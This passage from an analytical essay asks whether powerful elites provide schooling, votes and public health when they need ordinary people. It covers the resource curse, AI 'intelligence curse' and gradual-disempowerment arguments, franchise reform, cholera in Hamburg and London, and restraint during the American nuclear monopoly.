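They analysed 455 Conservative and Liberal MPs with an ordered probit, a method that estimates how strongly a factor moves an MP from opposing the bill, through abstaining, to supporting it. After they adjusted for income, the coefficient on skilled employment was 5.73. It fell to 4.18 when they also adjusted for the proportion of nonconformists, who were Protestants outside the Church of England, and to 2.62 when they adjusted for party and for Scotland and Wales as well. If skilled employment had no effect, an estimate as large as 2.62 would still occur by chance slightly more than one time in twenty. Party mattered far more, since by these estimates being a Conservative rather than a Liberal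 moved an MP toward the bill as much as a 66-point increase in his county's percentage of skilled employment.

Galor and Moav argue that skilled employment partly determined which party a county elected, because counties where it was one percentage point higher were about 1.7 points less likely to have a Liberal MP. If voters chose Conservatives for their education policy, adjusting for party hides some of the effect of skilled employment. But voters had many other reasons to choose a party. The theory has better support from an income tax bill in the same year. Skilled employment did not predict how MPs voted on that bill, so the MPs from these counties were not voting together on everything.

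The measure of skilled employment is a bigger problem. Galor and Moav took it from an older dataset that labelled the category "middle class", and it includes shops, banks and the professions as well as engineering, so a county with many shopkeepers and clerks could score highly. The result may therefore reflect middle-class voters and have little to do with what factory owners needed.

People at the time argued about the Act mostly on religious grounds. Nonconformists deeply resented that it gave public money to Church of England and Roman Catholic schools. *Education Act 1902* (2013), an unsigned history page, also connects the Act with the Efficiency Movement, a campaign to make British institutions less wasteful. Naumenkova, in *The impact of the 1902 Education Act in Great Britain*, finds that the religious quarrel turned county council elections into party contests and helped the divided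 Liberals to reunite. That would explain the party split without any reference to skilled labour. But some owners of capital did care about training. Goldin (2001), in *The Human-Capital Century and American Leadership*, mentions Alfred Mosely, a diamond-mine owner who paid for a commission to visit the United States in 1902 to study labour and education.

The labour movement mostly opposed the Education Act 1902, though in Galor and Moav's model workers welcome schools. According to the encyclopedia article *Education Act 1902*, the new secondary schools kept out all but a few working-class children, and reformers complained that they had wanted a highway and received a ladder. An employer who needs some foremen and many labourers has a reason to provide advanced schooling for only a few workers' children. So even if Galor and Moav are right about his motives, how much schooling he will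 pay for depends on how many skilled people he can use.

### States that live on oil

Oil brings in a great deal of money and needs few workers. Political scientists call a government that gets most of its income this way a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) uses the economist Hazem Beblawi's definition, in which foreigners pay the money, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help earn it. The armed groups in eastern Congo behaved like small rentier states when they stopped governing villages and taxed coltan instead.

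Ross describes several ways oil might keep dictators in power. A government with oil can tax people lightly, and people who pay little tax may demand less say in how the government spends money. It can also buy off opponents and pay for more police and soldiers. An economy that grows by exporting oil may never produce the educated urban workforce that tends to demand democracy. Specialists on the Middle East have found some examples that fit the tax argument. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil, and people in Jordan pressed for more representation when foreign aid fell in the 1980s. But Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led to demands for democracy, though heavy taxes had produced revolts.

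Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil were more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals had a similar association with authoritarianism, but exports of farm products did not. This is consistent with the idea that a government is restrained by its need for people, since farming takes many workers. It is also consistent with the idea that what matters is who gets the money, since farm income goes mostly to private owners.

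Comparing countries in this way has a serious weakness, which is that dictatorship can itself cause dependence on oil. Ross measured dependence by dividing the value of oil exports by the size of the economy. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil, but a corrupt dictator has ruined every other industry in one of them. If its economy is worth $20 billion and the other's is worth $100 billion, it counts as five times as dependent on oil. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argue that conflict and weak institutions do cause dependence in this way. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a review from New York University's Development Research Institute, reports that they found better institutions and faster growth in countries with more resources in the ground.

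In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid the problem by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratise more slowly, as it comes to rely on oil. They found no sign of this, and some of their estimates suggested the opposite. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites a similar finding by the political scientist Thad Dunning that Latin American countries with oil had been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

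In *The Big Oil Change* (2012 draft, published 2014), Andersen and Ross reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data. They objected that the earlier analysis assumed the relationship between oil wealth and democracy had stayed the same for two centuries. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the profit themselves. Looking separately at the years since about 1980, Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth did make a transition to democracy less likely.

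This is a good reply, because rentier theory is about money that reaches the ruler, so oil profits that went to shareholders in London or New York should have had little effect. Still, it limits the supporting evidence to a few decades, during which the collapse of Soviet power brought down many dictatorships without oil. That evidence supports the conclusion that oil has helped dictators survive in recent times, but not that oil destroys established democracies.

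Autocracies can differ greatly in how well their people live. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on AI by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, quotes a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two oil autocracies that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's welfare state to its ruler's fear of revolt. Whatever the reason, a ruler who does not need his people's work can still do a great deal for them.

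Norway is the usual example of a country that has made good use of its oil. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of its economy, which put it between Syria and Iran in Ross's list. Its people are among the richest in the world, and its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each of them. But when Norway found its oil at the end of the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a free press. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts that countries without such a history can easily copy Norway. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

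Norway therefore shows that oil money does not force a government to neglect its people, but it does not show how a dictatorship with oil could become like Norway. Norway also still needs its people. Oil brings in about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, so most of the rest has to come from taxing what Norwegians earn and spend, and the country relies on its citizens to staff its hospitals and army. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the five poorest countries in the world, Drago and Laine put mining's share of government revenue at about a third. The two governments depend on resource money to about the same extent, so something else must explain the difference between them.

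### The argument about AI

Drago and Laine believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any work a person can do, would create the incentives of an oil state almost everywhere. They call this the intelligence curse. They think AGI should be compared to oil, not to the steam engine, which made workers more productive. Like oil, AGI takes immense capital to develop, and they expect a few companies and states to control it.

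*The Intelligence Curse* accepts a strong version of the claim that the powerful act from interest: "Powerful actors don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart." People matter to the powerful because they bring in taxes or profits, or because they can remove a government. A technology company gives its programmers free meals and laundry because another company would otherwise hire them. If AI can do the work better for less money, the company will stop hiring, and governments will get their revenue from taxing AI companies instead of wages. Schools, courts and public transport will then no longer earn back what they cost the state, and people without wages will have less power to object.

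Drago and Laine agree that people will always want human teachers, but say that no one with money will have a reason to pay for the school. They also answer the objection that companies need customers. They expect the owners of land, energy and computing power to trade with one another for their own purposes, such as settling Mars, in an economy that mostly bypasses ordinary consumers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish between two ways in which people influence large institutions. They vote, strike and boycott. They also have influence simply because the institutions cannot run without them. Applied to the state, the argument covers three things that people provide:

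- *Taxes.* A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and let them innovate, and it loses that reason when most taxable income comes from AI.
- *Police and soldiers.* A government cannot do too much harm to the families of the people who protect it, and those people may refuse an order. Machines have no families in the villages they attack, and they do not refuse unless someone has designed them to.
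- *Law.* Human officials and judges soften rules when they apply them. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, it may also become too complicated for people to use without AI.

The two accounts differ about who benefits. Drago and Laine expect a small number of people to stay on top, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that anyone plans to seize power or manages to keep it. In their account, officials gradually hand tasks over to AI because it is cheaper or more obedient, partly under pressure from rival states, until even the leaders are approving decisions they cannot understand. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say. In the worse one, they cannot afford food or land because AI systems have more profitable uses for the same resources.

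Both arguments hold only if AI makes human labour dispensable, incentives prevail over institutions and goodwill, and people's existing rights fail to protect them.

### Whether labour becomes dispensable

According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century. This corresponds to an *α* of about 0.4 in the schooling model. The argument about AI amounts to a forecast that *α* will approach 1.

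Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how to tax AI, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to work out what this would do to governments. The most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of national income, is

*(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))*

where *ε* says how strongly the taxable work that people do responds to the tax. The table combines this formula with the condition for schools. It assumes that *ε* is 0.5 and that the first pound of schooling still adds 1 per cent to a worker's skill. The combination is only an illustration, since Galor and Moav kept *α* fixed.

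| Workers' share of income | Most that labour taxes can raise | Capital per worker at which owners want schools |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% of national income | £67 |
| 30% | 26% | £233 |
| 10% | 10% | £900 |
| 1% | 1% | £9,900 |

The tax column supports Drago and Laine, because a government cannot tax wages that people no longer earn. The last column supports them less clearly, because AI would probably also increase the capital that each remaining worker uses. If workers' share fell to 10 per cent but each used £2,000 of capital, owners would still gain by paying for schools. In this model, that incentive disappears only when labour loses importance faster than capital accumulates. Drago and Laine assume the extreme case, in which AI could provide more cheaply anything that training a person would add.

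One objection is that earlier machines always left work for people to do. Irwin and colleagues report that most AI researchers expect AI to create new jobs and raise wages, but are less confident themselves. Displaced workers did find factory jobs during the first industrial revolution, but real wages stagnated between about 1790 and 1830 while output per worker grew quickly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that previous inventions took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, whereas AI may also be better at whatever work people move to next. In their simple simulation, wages first rise, because the tasks that only humans can do become more valuable, and then collapse before the last of those tasks is automated. If this is right, good wages in the coming years would not be strong evidence that wages will stay good.

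The available data show a limited effect so far. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Irwin and colleagues cite an earlier version of this research as an early warning. The gap could mean that AI has begun to replace people at the bottom of the career ladder, where employers train their future experts, but as the paper's title indicates, there had been no general loss of jobs. Irwin and colleagues also mention a White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on world output range from 1 to 45 per cent. Given that range, it is reasonable to take the premise seriously but not to treat it as established.

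### Whether incentives outweigh institutions and goodwill

Drago and Laine admit that cultures and governments change slowly, but argue that incentives matter more in the long run. Their evidence includes the resource curse and examples from the history of technology. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm armies of ordinary men, and inequality fell. In their essay on the social contract, they also cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that nearly all farming societies became hierarchical, while industrial ones had to give people more education and freedom to prosper.

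These examples make it likely that incentives matter, but they do not show how much institutions can resist them. Oil is the closest comparison, but its effect is disputed, seems to apply mainly to dictatorships, and is compatible with outcomes as different as those in Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Writers on AI tend to make the effect sound simpler. Irwin and colleagues, for example, say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The history of schools also suggests that economic incentives are not the whole explanation, since Prussian kings and American towns paid for schools without needing a skilled industrial workforce.

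Defenders of the argument can reply that no government has ever been able to do without people. Kings needed soldiers, and even an oil state needs people to guard the wells. Kulveit and colleagues observe that because this dependence has never been absent, it is hard to see how much it has mattered. This is a fair point about Norway, which might not keep behaving well if it lost its remaining reasons to care about taxpayers. But it also means the past cannot confirm the forecast. The armed groups in Congo come closest to a direct test, but they had no elections or courts to restrain them.

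A different objection is that AI could make it very cheap to support everyone. If it multiplied output by twenty, the powerful could keep everyone at today's standard of living for about 5 per cent of what the economy produced. Even a ruler who cared very little about other people might agree to that. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften the harm, but they think greed and competition have no natural limit, and that nobody should feel safe in an arrangement where they have no power. The calculation also depends on what becomes abundant. AI could make medicine and entertainment nearly free without producing more land, and it might increase the demand for energy. People living on a fixed allowance could then find food and housing harder to afford even as the economy boomed.

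This objection weakens the argument considerably when a ruler has some decency or fears shame, but only a little when a ruler would rather have the 5 per cent. Equatorial Guinea's record shows that such rulers exist.

### Whether existing rights hold

People who lose their wages may still have votes, savings and legal rights. Norwegians own their country's oil fund through the state, so they benefit from it without having to work on an oil rig. Citizens could similarly own shares in AI companies, or vote for a tax on AI and divide the proceeds. If a court could make the powerful pay, their incentives would matter little.

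Drago and Laine reply that voters get their way partly because governments need them for other things, and that a country that taxed AI heavily to support its people might fall behind its rivals. They also doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people, since surveillance and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state funded by its citizens depends on them, but redistribution would reverse that dependence and give officials a new means of pressure. Solving the economic problem this way would require people to trust the government more when it had less reason to earn that trust.

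Neither reply shows that rights must fail. A constitution can require payments, and judges and officials have often enforced laws that the powerful disliked. But enforcement requires willing people, so soldiers and police matter more to the argument than taxes do. A government that lost its revenue from taxing wages but kept a human army would still have to worry about what the army would tolerate. A government with an automated army could ignore a court even if it still depended on taxing wages, at least until people stopped working. The danger therefore depends a good deal on which jobs AI takes over first and who controls the machines that replace soldiers.

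Irwin and colleagues want governments to act before they lose the incentive. They propose research on a *token tax*. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies usually charge by the token. With a 10 per cent tax, a company would owe the government ten cents for every dollar it billed. The tax would apply only to final consumers, and each country would collect it on what people used there, so poorer countries would receive revenue even if they had no AI companies or data centres. To prevent cheating, the cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and if that also failed, the cloud company would inspect the system itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the tax could discourage innovation and that countries with powerful AI industries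 might block it.

A token tax would help replace lost revenue, but a state that relied on it would resemble an oil state, because it would have money to spend on its citizens without depending on what they earned. The tax might also protect some jobs by making AI more expensive. But Irwin and colleagues rate its risk to innovation as low, and a tax too light to discourage companies from building AI is unlikely to stop many of them from replacing workers with it.

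Drago and Laine would rather keep people useful, by developing technologies that help them earn a living and by preventing any company or government from monopolising AI. The powerful would then still depend on everyone else, so people would not have to rely on a promise. But this can work only if human labour never becomes as dispensable as the argument for the intelligence curse assumes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people are losing, for instance by tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, but they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss.

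## Dangers the powerful cannot escape: revolt, disease and nuclear war

People whom the powerful do not need can still endanger them. An unemployed labourer adds nothing to a landowner's income, but he can burn the landowner's barns, and if he catches cholera he can pass it on. Such a danger gives a selfish elite a reason to pay for reform if

*C < (p₀ − p₁) × L × (1 − x)*

Here *C* is what the reform costs the elite, *p₀* and *p₁* are the chances of disaster without and with the reform, and *L* is what the elite would lose in a disaster. *x* is the part of that loss the elite could avoid by leaving, shutting itself off or moving its money abroad.

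Suppose the merchants of a port would lose £1 million in an epidemic, and clean water would cut the chance of one from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. If they have to stay, they should be willing to pay up to £250,000 for the water. If country houses and foreign investments would save them four-fifths of the loss, they should pay no more than £50,000.

Even when the inequality holds, the elite may do nothing, because each merchant would like the others to pay. The elite may also find a cheaper way to reduce the danger, such as hiring more police. It also has to guess at these quantities, and may guess badly if it lacks what the sociologist Abram de Swaan calls social consciousness, an awareness of how much its own fate depends on the poor.

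### Why the vote and not a handout

During the nineteenth century, elites in much of Europe gave the vote to poorer people who could be expected to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites did this to prevent revolution. The puzzle is why they did not hand out money instead, which would have let them stay in charge.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can overthrow the elite only in years of unrest. In such a year, the elite can tax itself and share out the proceeds. But the poor know that the elite will stop paying once the danger passes, which may be by the next year, so they judge the offer by what it will be worth then. The right to vote is worth more to them because it changes who sets the taxes, so the transfers continue after the unrest ends.

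Let *w* be a poor family's yearly income, *m* the most that the elite can transfer to it in a year, *q* the chance that any given year is a dangerous one, and *δ* the discount factor. If the elite pays *m* now and in every later year of danger, the family is as well off as with a steady income of

*w + m(1 − δ(1 − q))*

With *w* = 10, *m* = 5 and *δ* = 0.9, democracy gives the poor *w + m* = 15 a year. Suppose a revolution would be worth 13, because it would destroy part of what the poor hoped to seize. If dangerous years come one year in ten, the promise of handouts is worth 10.95, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If dangerous years come six years in ten, the promise is worth 13.2, and the elite can keep its power by paying handouts.

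The model therefore implies that people who can often threaten the elite are less likely to get the vote than people who rarely can. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and a strong labour movement, but where Chancellor Otto von Bismarck offered workers social insurance instead of democracy. The example is awkward because all German men over 25 had been able to vote for the imperial parliament since the early 1870s. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that landlords controlled the rural vote and that the parliament could not appoint ministers. This fairly describes where power lay, but it means that giving people the vote does not bind an elite unless those elected can govern.

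The vote is also a poor guarantee if the elite can take it back, which the model assumes they cannot do. The revolution of 1848 gave all French men the vote, but a law of 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year.

The best evidence for the theory is the timing of reforms. The ideas of Rousseau and Paine had circulated in Europe for decades before most elites acted on them. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the British franchise to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need. A sharp recession and riots in Hyde Park in 1866 preceded the Reform Act of 1867. Sweden's conservatives gave way on voting rights in 1918, when revolutions had just broken out in Russia and Germany and workers were protesting at home.

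Politicians may instead have widened the franchise to win elections. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the 1867 Act, passed by Disraeli's Conservatives, increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs and only 45 per cent in the counties, where the party was strongest. The Conservatives then lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that women's suffrage in Britain is a large exception to their theory. They say it owed more to changing values, because suffragettes could not start a revolution, although they could blow up letter boxes.

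### The Swing riots

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began riots that spread across southern and eastern England. Rioters burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers, many of whom received threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote at the time, and cities as large as Manchester had no member of parliament. A new Whig government under Earl Grey proposed a limited reform, which passed the Commons in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. Grey then called an election that became in effect a referendum on the bill.

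Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used the 1831 election to test whether fear of revolution changed votes. They counted how many of 2,818 riots had happened within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. In the average constituency, reformers (the Whigs and their Radical allies) won 42.9 per cent of the seats in 1830, before nearly all the riots, and 56.6 per cent in 1831. After adjusting for earlier support, patronage, occupations and other local differences, Aidt and Franck found that each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share by 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so on this estimate the riots account for about a third of the swing, although Aidt and Franck put it at half.

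Riots might have happened mostly in places that were turning toward the Whigs for other reasons. To address this, Aidt and Franck relied on the riots' spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where they began. A town's distance from Sevenoaks by road affected how many riots it had, and presumably had little to do with its politics. Using only the differences in rioting that this distance predicts, they found an effect five times as large, which is enough to explain the whole swing. This larger estimate is less reliable because distance from Sevenoaks is hard to separate from other differences between the southeast and the rest of England, and it predicts the riots only weakly once latitude and longitude are taken into account.

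Other checks support the basic finding. The riots do not predict how the same places voted in 1830, as they would if rioters had chosen Whig areas. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect, which suggests that voters reacted to what they had seen themselves.

Fear had less effect on the politicians. Aidt and Franck's later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role in how MPs voted in March 1831. Violent unrest had some influence in urban areas and none in rural ones. The Whig leaders had also favoured limited reform long before the riots. Grey told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution", but he needed to persuade people who disliked reform, so his words are better evidence of what he thought would frighten them than of his own motives.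 Aidt and Franck say that reform would almost certainly have come without the riots, though not in 1832.

The rioters gained very little. The Reform Act gave the vote to people with property worth £10 a year in the towns and to the larger tenants in the counties, raising the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent. The labourers did not get the vote until 1884. The courts had 19 of them hanged and nearly 500 transported to Australia. According to Aidt and Franck, voters wanted to satisfy middle-class reformers, who might otherwise have used the riots to start a revolution. This made sense for the elite, who could win over the potential leaders of a future uprising through reform and deal with the labourers by force.

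The danger of revolt therefore did not ensure that the elite would treat potential rebels well. The Chartists, who led the largest mass movement of the century, demanded votes for all men and got nothing in 1848. But Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats led to pre-emptive reforms not only in England but also elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

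Even a modest threat can help persuade the powerful to act if someone uses it well. Hossain, Moore and colleagues (1999), in *Elites, Poverty, and Development*, describe how the social investigator Charles Booth persuaded comfortable Victorians to support action against poverty while the poor were getting better off. He told them that the London dock strike of 1889 had come from poverty and might lead to wider unrest, but also that the poor were respectable, hard-working people much like themselves.

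### Elites who wanted sewers

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that an elite can gain from sharing the vote even when it faces no threat. Like Bueno de Mesquita in his account of Leopold II, they think politicians can win a few supporters with favours but need public goods to please many. They add that existing voters may therefore want a larger electorate.

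Suppose a town has 100 voters, all from the elite, of whom 40 are undecided and the rest are loyal to one party or the other. A candidate has £100 to spend. He can give each undecided voter £2.50 or build a sewer worth £1.50 to everyone in the town, so he will give away the money. If the franchise is extended to 1,000 voters and 400 of them are undecided, he can offer each undecided voter only 25 pence, so he will build the sewer. Sixty of the original 100 voters used to get nothing and now get a sewer, so a majority of the elite should vote to extend the franchise.

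Politicians at the time talked this way. In 1822 Russell compared how MPs from small and large boroughs had voted on spending he considered wasteful. In boroughs of fewer than 500 people, one MP had voted against it and 19 for it. In boroughs of more than 5,000, 66 had voted against it and 47 for it. Russell was campaigning for reform and chose which spending to call wasteful, but it is hard to create a gap that large through selection.

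Public spending also fits this theory. Poor relief fell from about 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century, whereas one would expect it to rise if the elite had extended the vote to buy off the poor. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Parliament made local councils more democratic in 1835, but not the bodies that handed out poor relief, and people who received relief could not vote.

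*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* classes Lizzeri and Persico's account as a collective-action theory, in which an elite shares power only when it cannot finance some valuable public project by itself. Their account has difficulty explaining why the project took so long. National life expectancy, which had stopped improving early in the century, did not start to rise again until the 1870s, forty years after the first Reform Act. Acemoglu and Robinson can also point to later redistribution, since taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927.

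Lizzeri and Persico do not deny that fear of revolt helped extend the vote, and the two accounts can both be partly right. Riots better explain when reform passed, while the demand for public works better explains what the reformed governments spent. If Lizzeri and Persico are even half right, some extensions of the vote did not require the danger of revolt. But the elite they describe was also responding to a danger, since it wanted sewers largely because of cholera, which killed 32,000 people in England in 1831–32.

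### Cholera in Hamburg and Altona

In 1892, merchants and property owners ran Hamburg, a self-governing city-state within the German Empire. Most workers could not vote, and the constitution reserved half the seats in the Citizens' Assembly for property owners and notables. The city pumped its drinking water unfiltered from the Elbe. Altona, a poorer industrial city in Prussia, adjoined Hamburg. It drew its water from the Elbe downstream of Hamburg's sewers, but had filtered it through sand since 1859.

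Richard Evans's *Death in Hamburg* (1987) describes how Hamburg, the richer city, put off building water filters. The Senate and the Citizens' Assembly argued for years about the cost and who should pay it. Landlords, who were well represented in the Assembly, resisted charges that would fall on them. The two bodies approved the filters in 1890, but the works were still unfinished when cholera arrived in August 1892. Officials then waited several days before admitting the epidemic, knowing that quarantine would stop trade.

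| | Hamburg | Altona |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply in 1892 | Elbe water, unfiltered | Elbe water, filtered since 1859 |
| Deaths from cholera | about 8,600 | about 330 |
| Deaths per 1,000 inhabitants | 13 | 2 |

Many of the Altona victims had probably caught the disease in Hamburg. Robert Koch, who had identified the cholera bacterium, found an even closer comparison on the boundary between the cities. A block of tenements on the Hamburg side happened to get its water from Altona, and its residents escaped cholera while people died in the buildings around them.

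Hamburg's leading families could escape part of the danger. They had servants to boil their water, and some left the city. Evans shows that the poor died at much higher rates. But the merchants could not move the port, and foreign governments quarantined ships from Hamburg. In the inequality, *x* was high for the merchants' lives and low for their businesses. They had good reason to build filters even if they cared only about trade.

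One reason is that they misjudged the risk. Many doctors in Hamburg followed Max von Pettenkofer, who believed that cholera depended on local soil conditions and that infected drinking water did not cause epidemics. The theory suited merchants because it implied that quarantine was useless. It also made filtering the water seem less urgent, although the city had had cholera epidemics before.

After the epidemic, the elite got the water filters working in May 1893, ahead of schedule. The city also created an institute of hygiene and later a system of housing inspection. In 1896 it made citizenship easier to obtain, so more workers could vote. When the Social Democrats began to win seats, the Assembly changed the rules again in 1906 to give richer voters more weight, but it kept the filters running. Clean water protected everybody, including the merchants and their port, while workers' votes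 threatened the merchants' control of the city.

In London a mistaken theory had the opposite effect. Most educated people believed that cholera came from foul air, which could spread from slums to wealthier districts. Lizzeri and Persico quote William Farr, who compiled the official statistics of deaths, warning in 1838 that epidemics from the East End "travel to the west and prove fatal". Even so, Parliament failed to settle on a plan for London's sewers after an epidemic killed more than 10,000 people there in 1853–54. It acted in the hot summer of 1858, when the stench of sewage in the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament. In less than three weeks, MPs passed a law that let the city's Board of Works borrow £3 million and start building. When cholera returned in 1866, it killed mostly people in the East End, where the new sewers were not yet in operation and a company had supplied unfiltered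 water.

Shared exposure to disease did not get those in power to act in Hamburg until thousands had died, or in London until MPs could smell the sewage. People also sometimes fight diseases that don't threaten them. Guinea worm, a painful parasite that people get from drinking pond water, poses no danger to Americans or Europeans, but since 1986 a campaign led by the Carter Center, an American charity, has helped reduce it from about 3.5 million cases a year to fewer than a hundred. The campaign is cheap compared with rebuilding a city's water supply, so it doesn't show that the rich will make large sacrifices for people whose diseases they cannot catch.

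### The American monopoly, 1945–49

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It carried out the only two nuclear attacks in history, both on Japan, which could not retaliate in kind. The first bomb, dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of the year. The second destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later. American leaders wanted to end the war without invading Japan, and they did not have to consider what a Japanese atomic bomb might do to San Francisco.

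But the monopoly did not lead to further attacks after Japan surrendered, even though some people called for them. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country that was not a firm ally build atomic weapons, and would destroy that country's capacity to make them before it had any. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Their reasoning shows that expecting a rival to be able to strike back soon can make a strong actor more aggressive, because it is safer to attack before the rival has that ability.

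The American government first tried an offer, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would take control of all dangerous atomic work, with inspectors and with punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and the plan failed. Few dominant powers have offered to surrender a decisive weapon, but this offer is weak evidence of self-sacrifice. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the last stage and still known how to build them afterward, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it had learned how.

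One explanation for the restraint that followed is that the United States had too few bombs to win. It had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It had many more by May 1949, but the Harmon report, a secret study by American officers, concluded that month that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people without making the Soviet Union surrender.

The same report concluded that the bombing would not stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The Soviet Union could not reach American cities, but it could attack America's allies, so the American monopoly on atomic bombs gave the United States less protection than it might seem. When Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin in 1948, President Harry Truman supplied the city by air instead of forcing a way through. American officials also felt less urgency because their intelligence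 services thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

Moral aversion also seems to have mattered. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. In 1948 Truman told advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He made these remarks in private, with no obvious reason to impress anyone. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that feelings like his, which the public increasingly shared, grew into a taboo against using nuclear weapons.

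The Korean War partly supports her view. When it ended in 1953, the United States had about a thousand atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and could hardly reach American cities. Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, considered using atomic bombs in Korea but did not. However, American bombers destroyed most of North Korea's cities and towns with conventional bombs, so the aversion to atomic weapons gave civilians little protection.

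It is hard to say how much each motive contributed. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union both because it would probably not win the war and because many Americans would find it repugnant. These years show that restraint did not require fear of nuclear retaliation, but it may still have required some self-interest, since the United States could have lost allies and might not have won a war.

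### Mutual vulnerability

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. It was close to the extreme case of the inequality, because almost everything that either government valued was at risk and neither had anywhere to escape. Even a tiny reduction in the chance of war was worth a large sacrifice.

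The American and Soviet governments sometimes acted to reduce this shared danger. In 1963 they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1972 they signed a treaty that limited each of them to two missile defence sites. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would then have to build more missiles. In effect, each side gave up some of its chance of escaping a nuclear attack so that both would have to be careful.

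Mutual vulnerability also gives governments a reason to take risks. If neither side wants a nuclear war, the one that seems more willing to let a crisis get out of hand may win concessions from the other. The economist Thomas Schelling described this as a competition in risk-taking. In October 1962, after the Soviet Union secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, the American military chiefs recommended air strikes and an invasion. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons that could be used against invading troops. According to some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo when American ships dropped explosives to force him to surface, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

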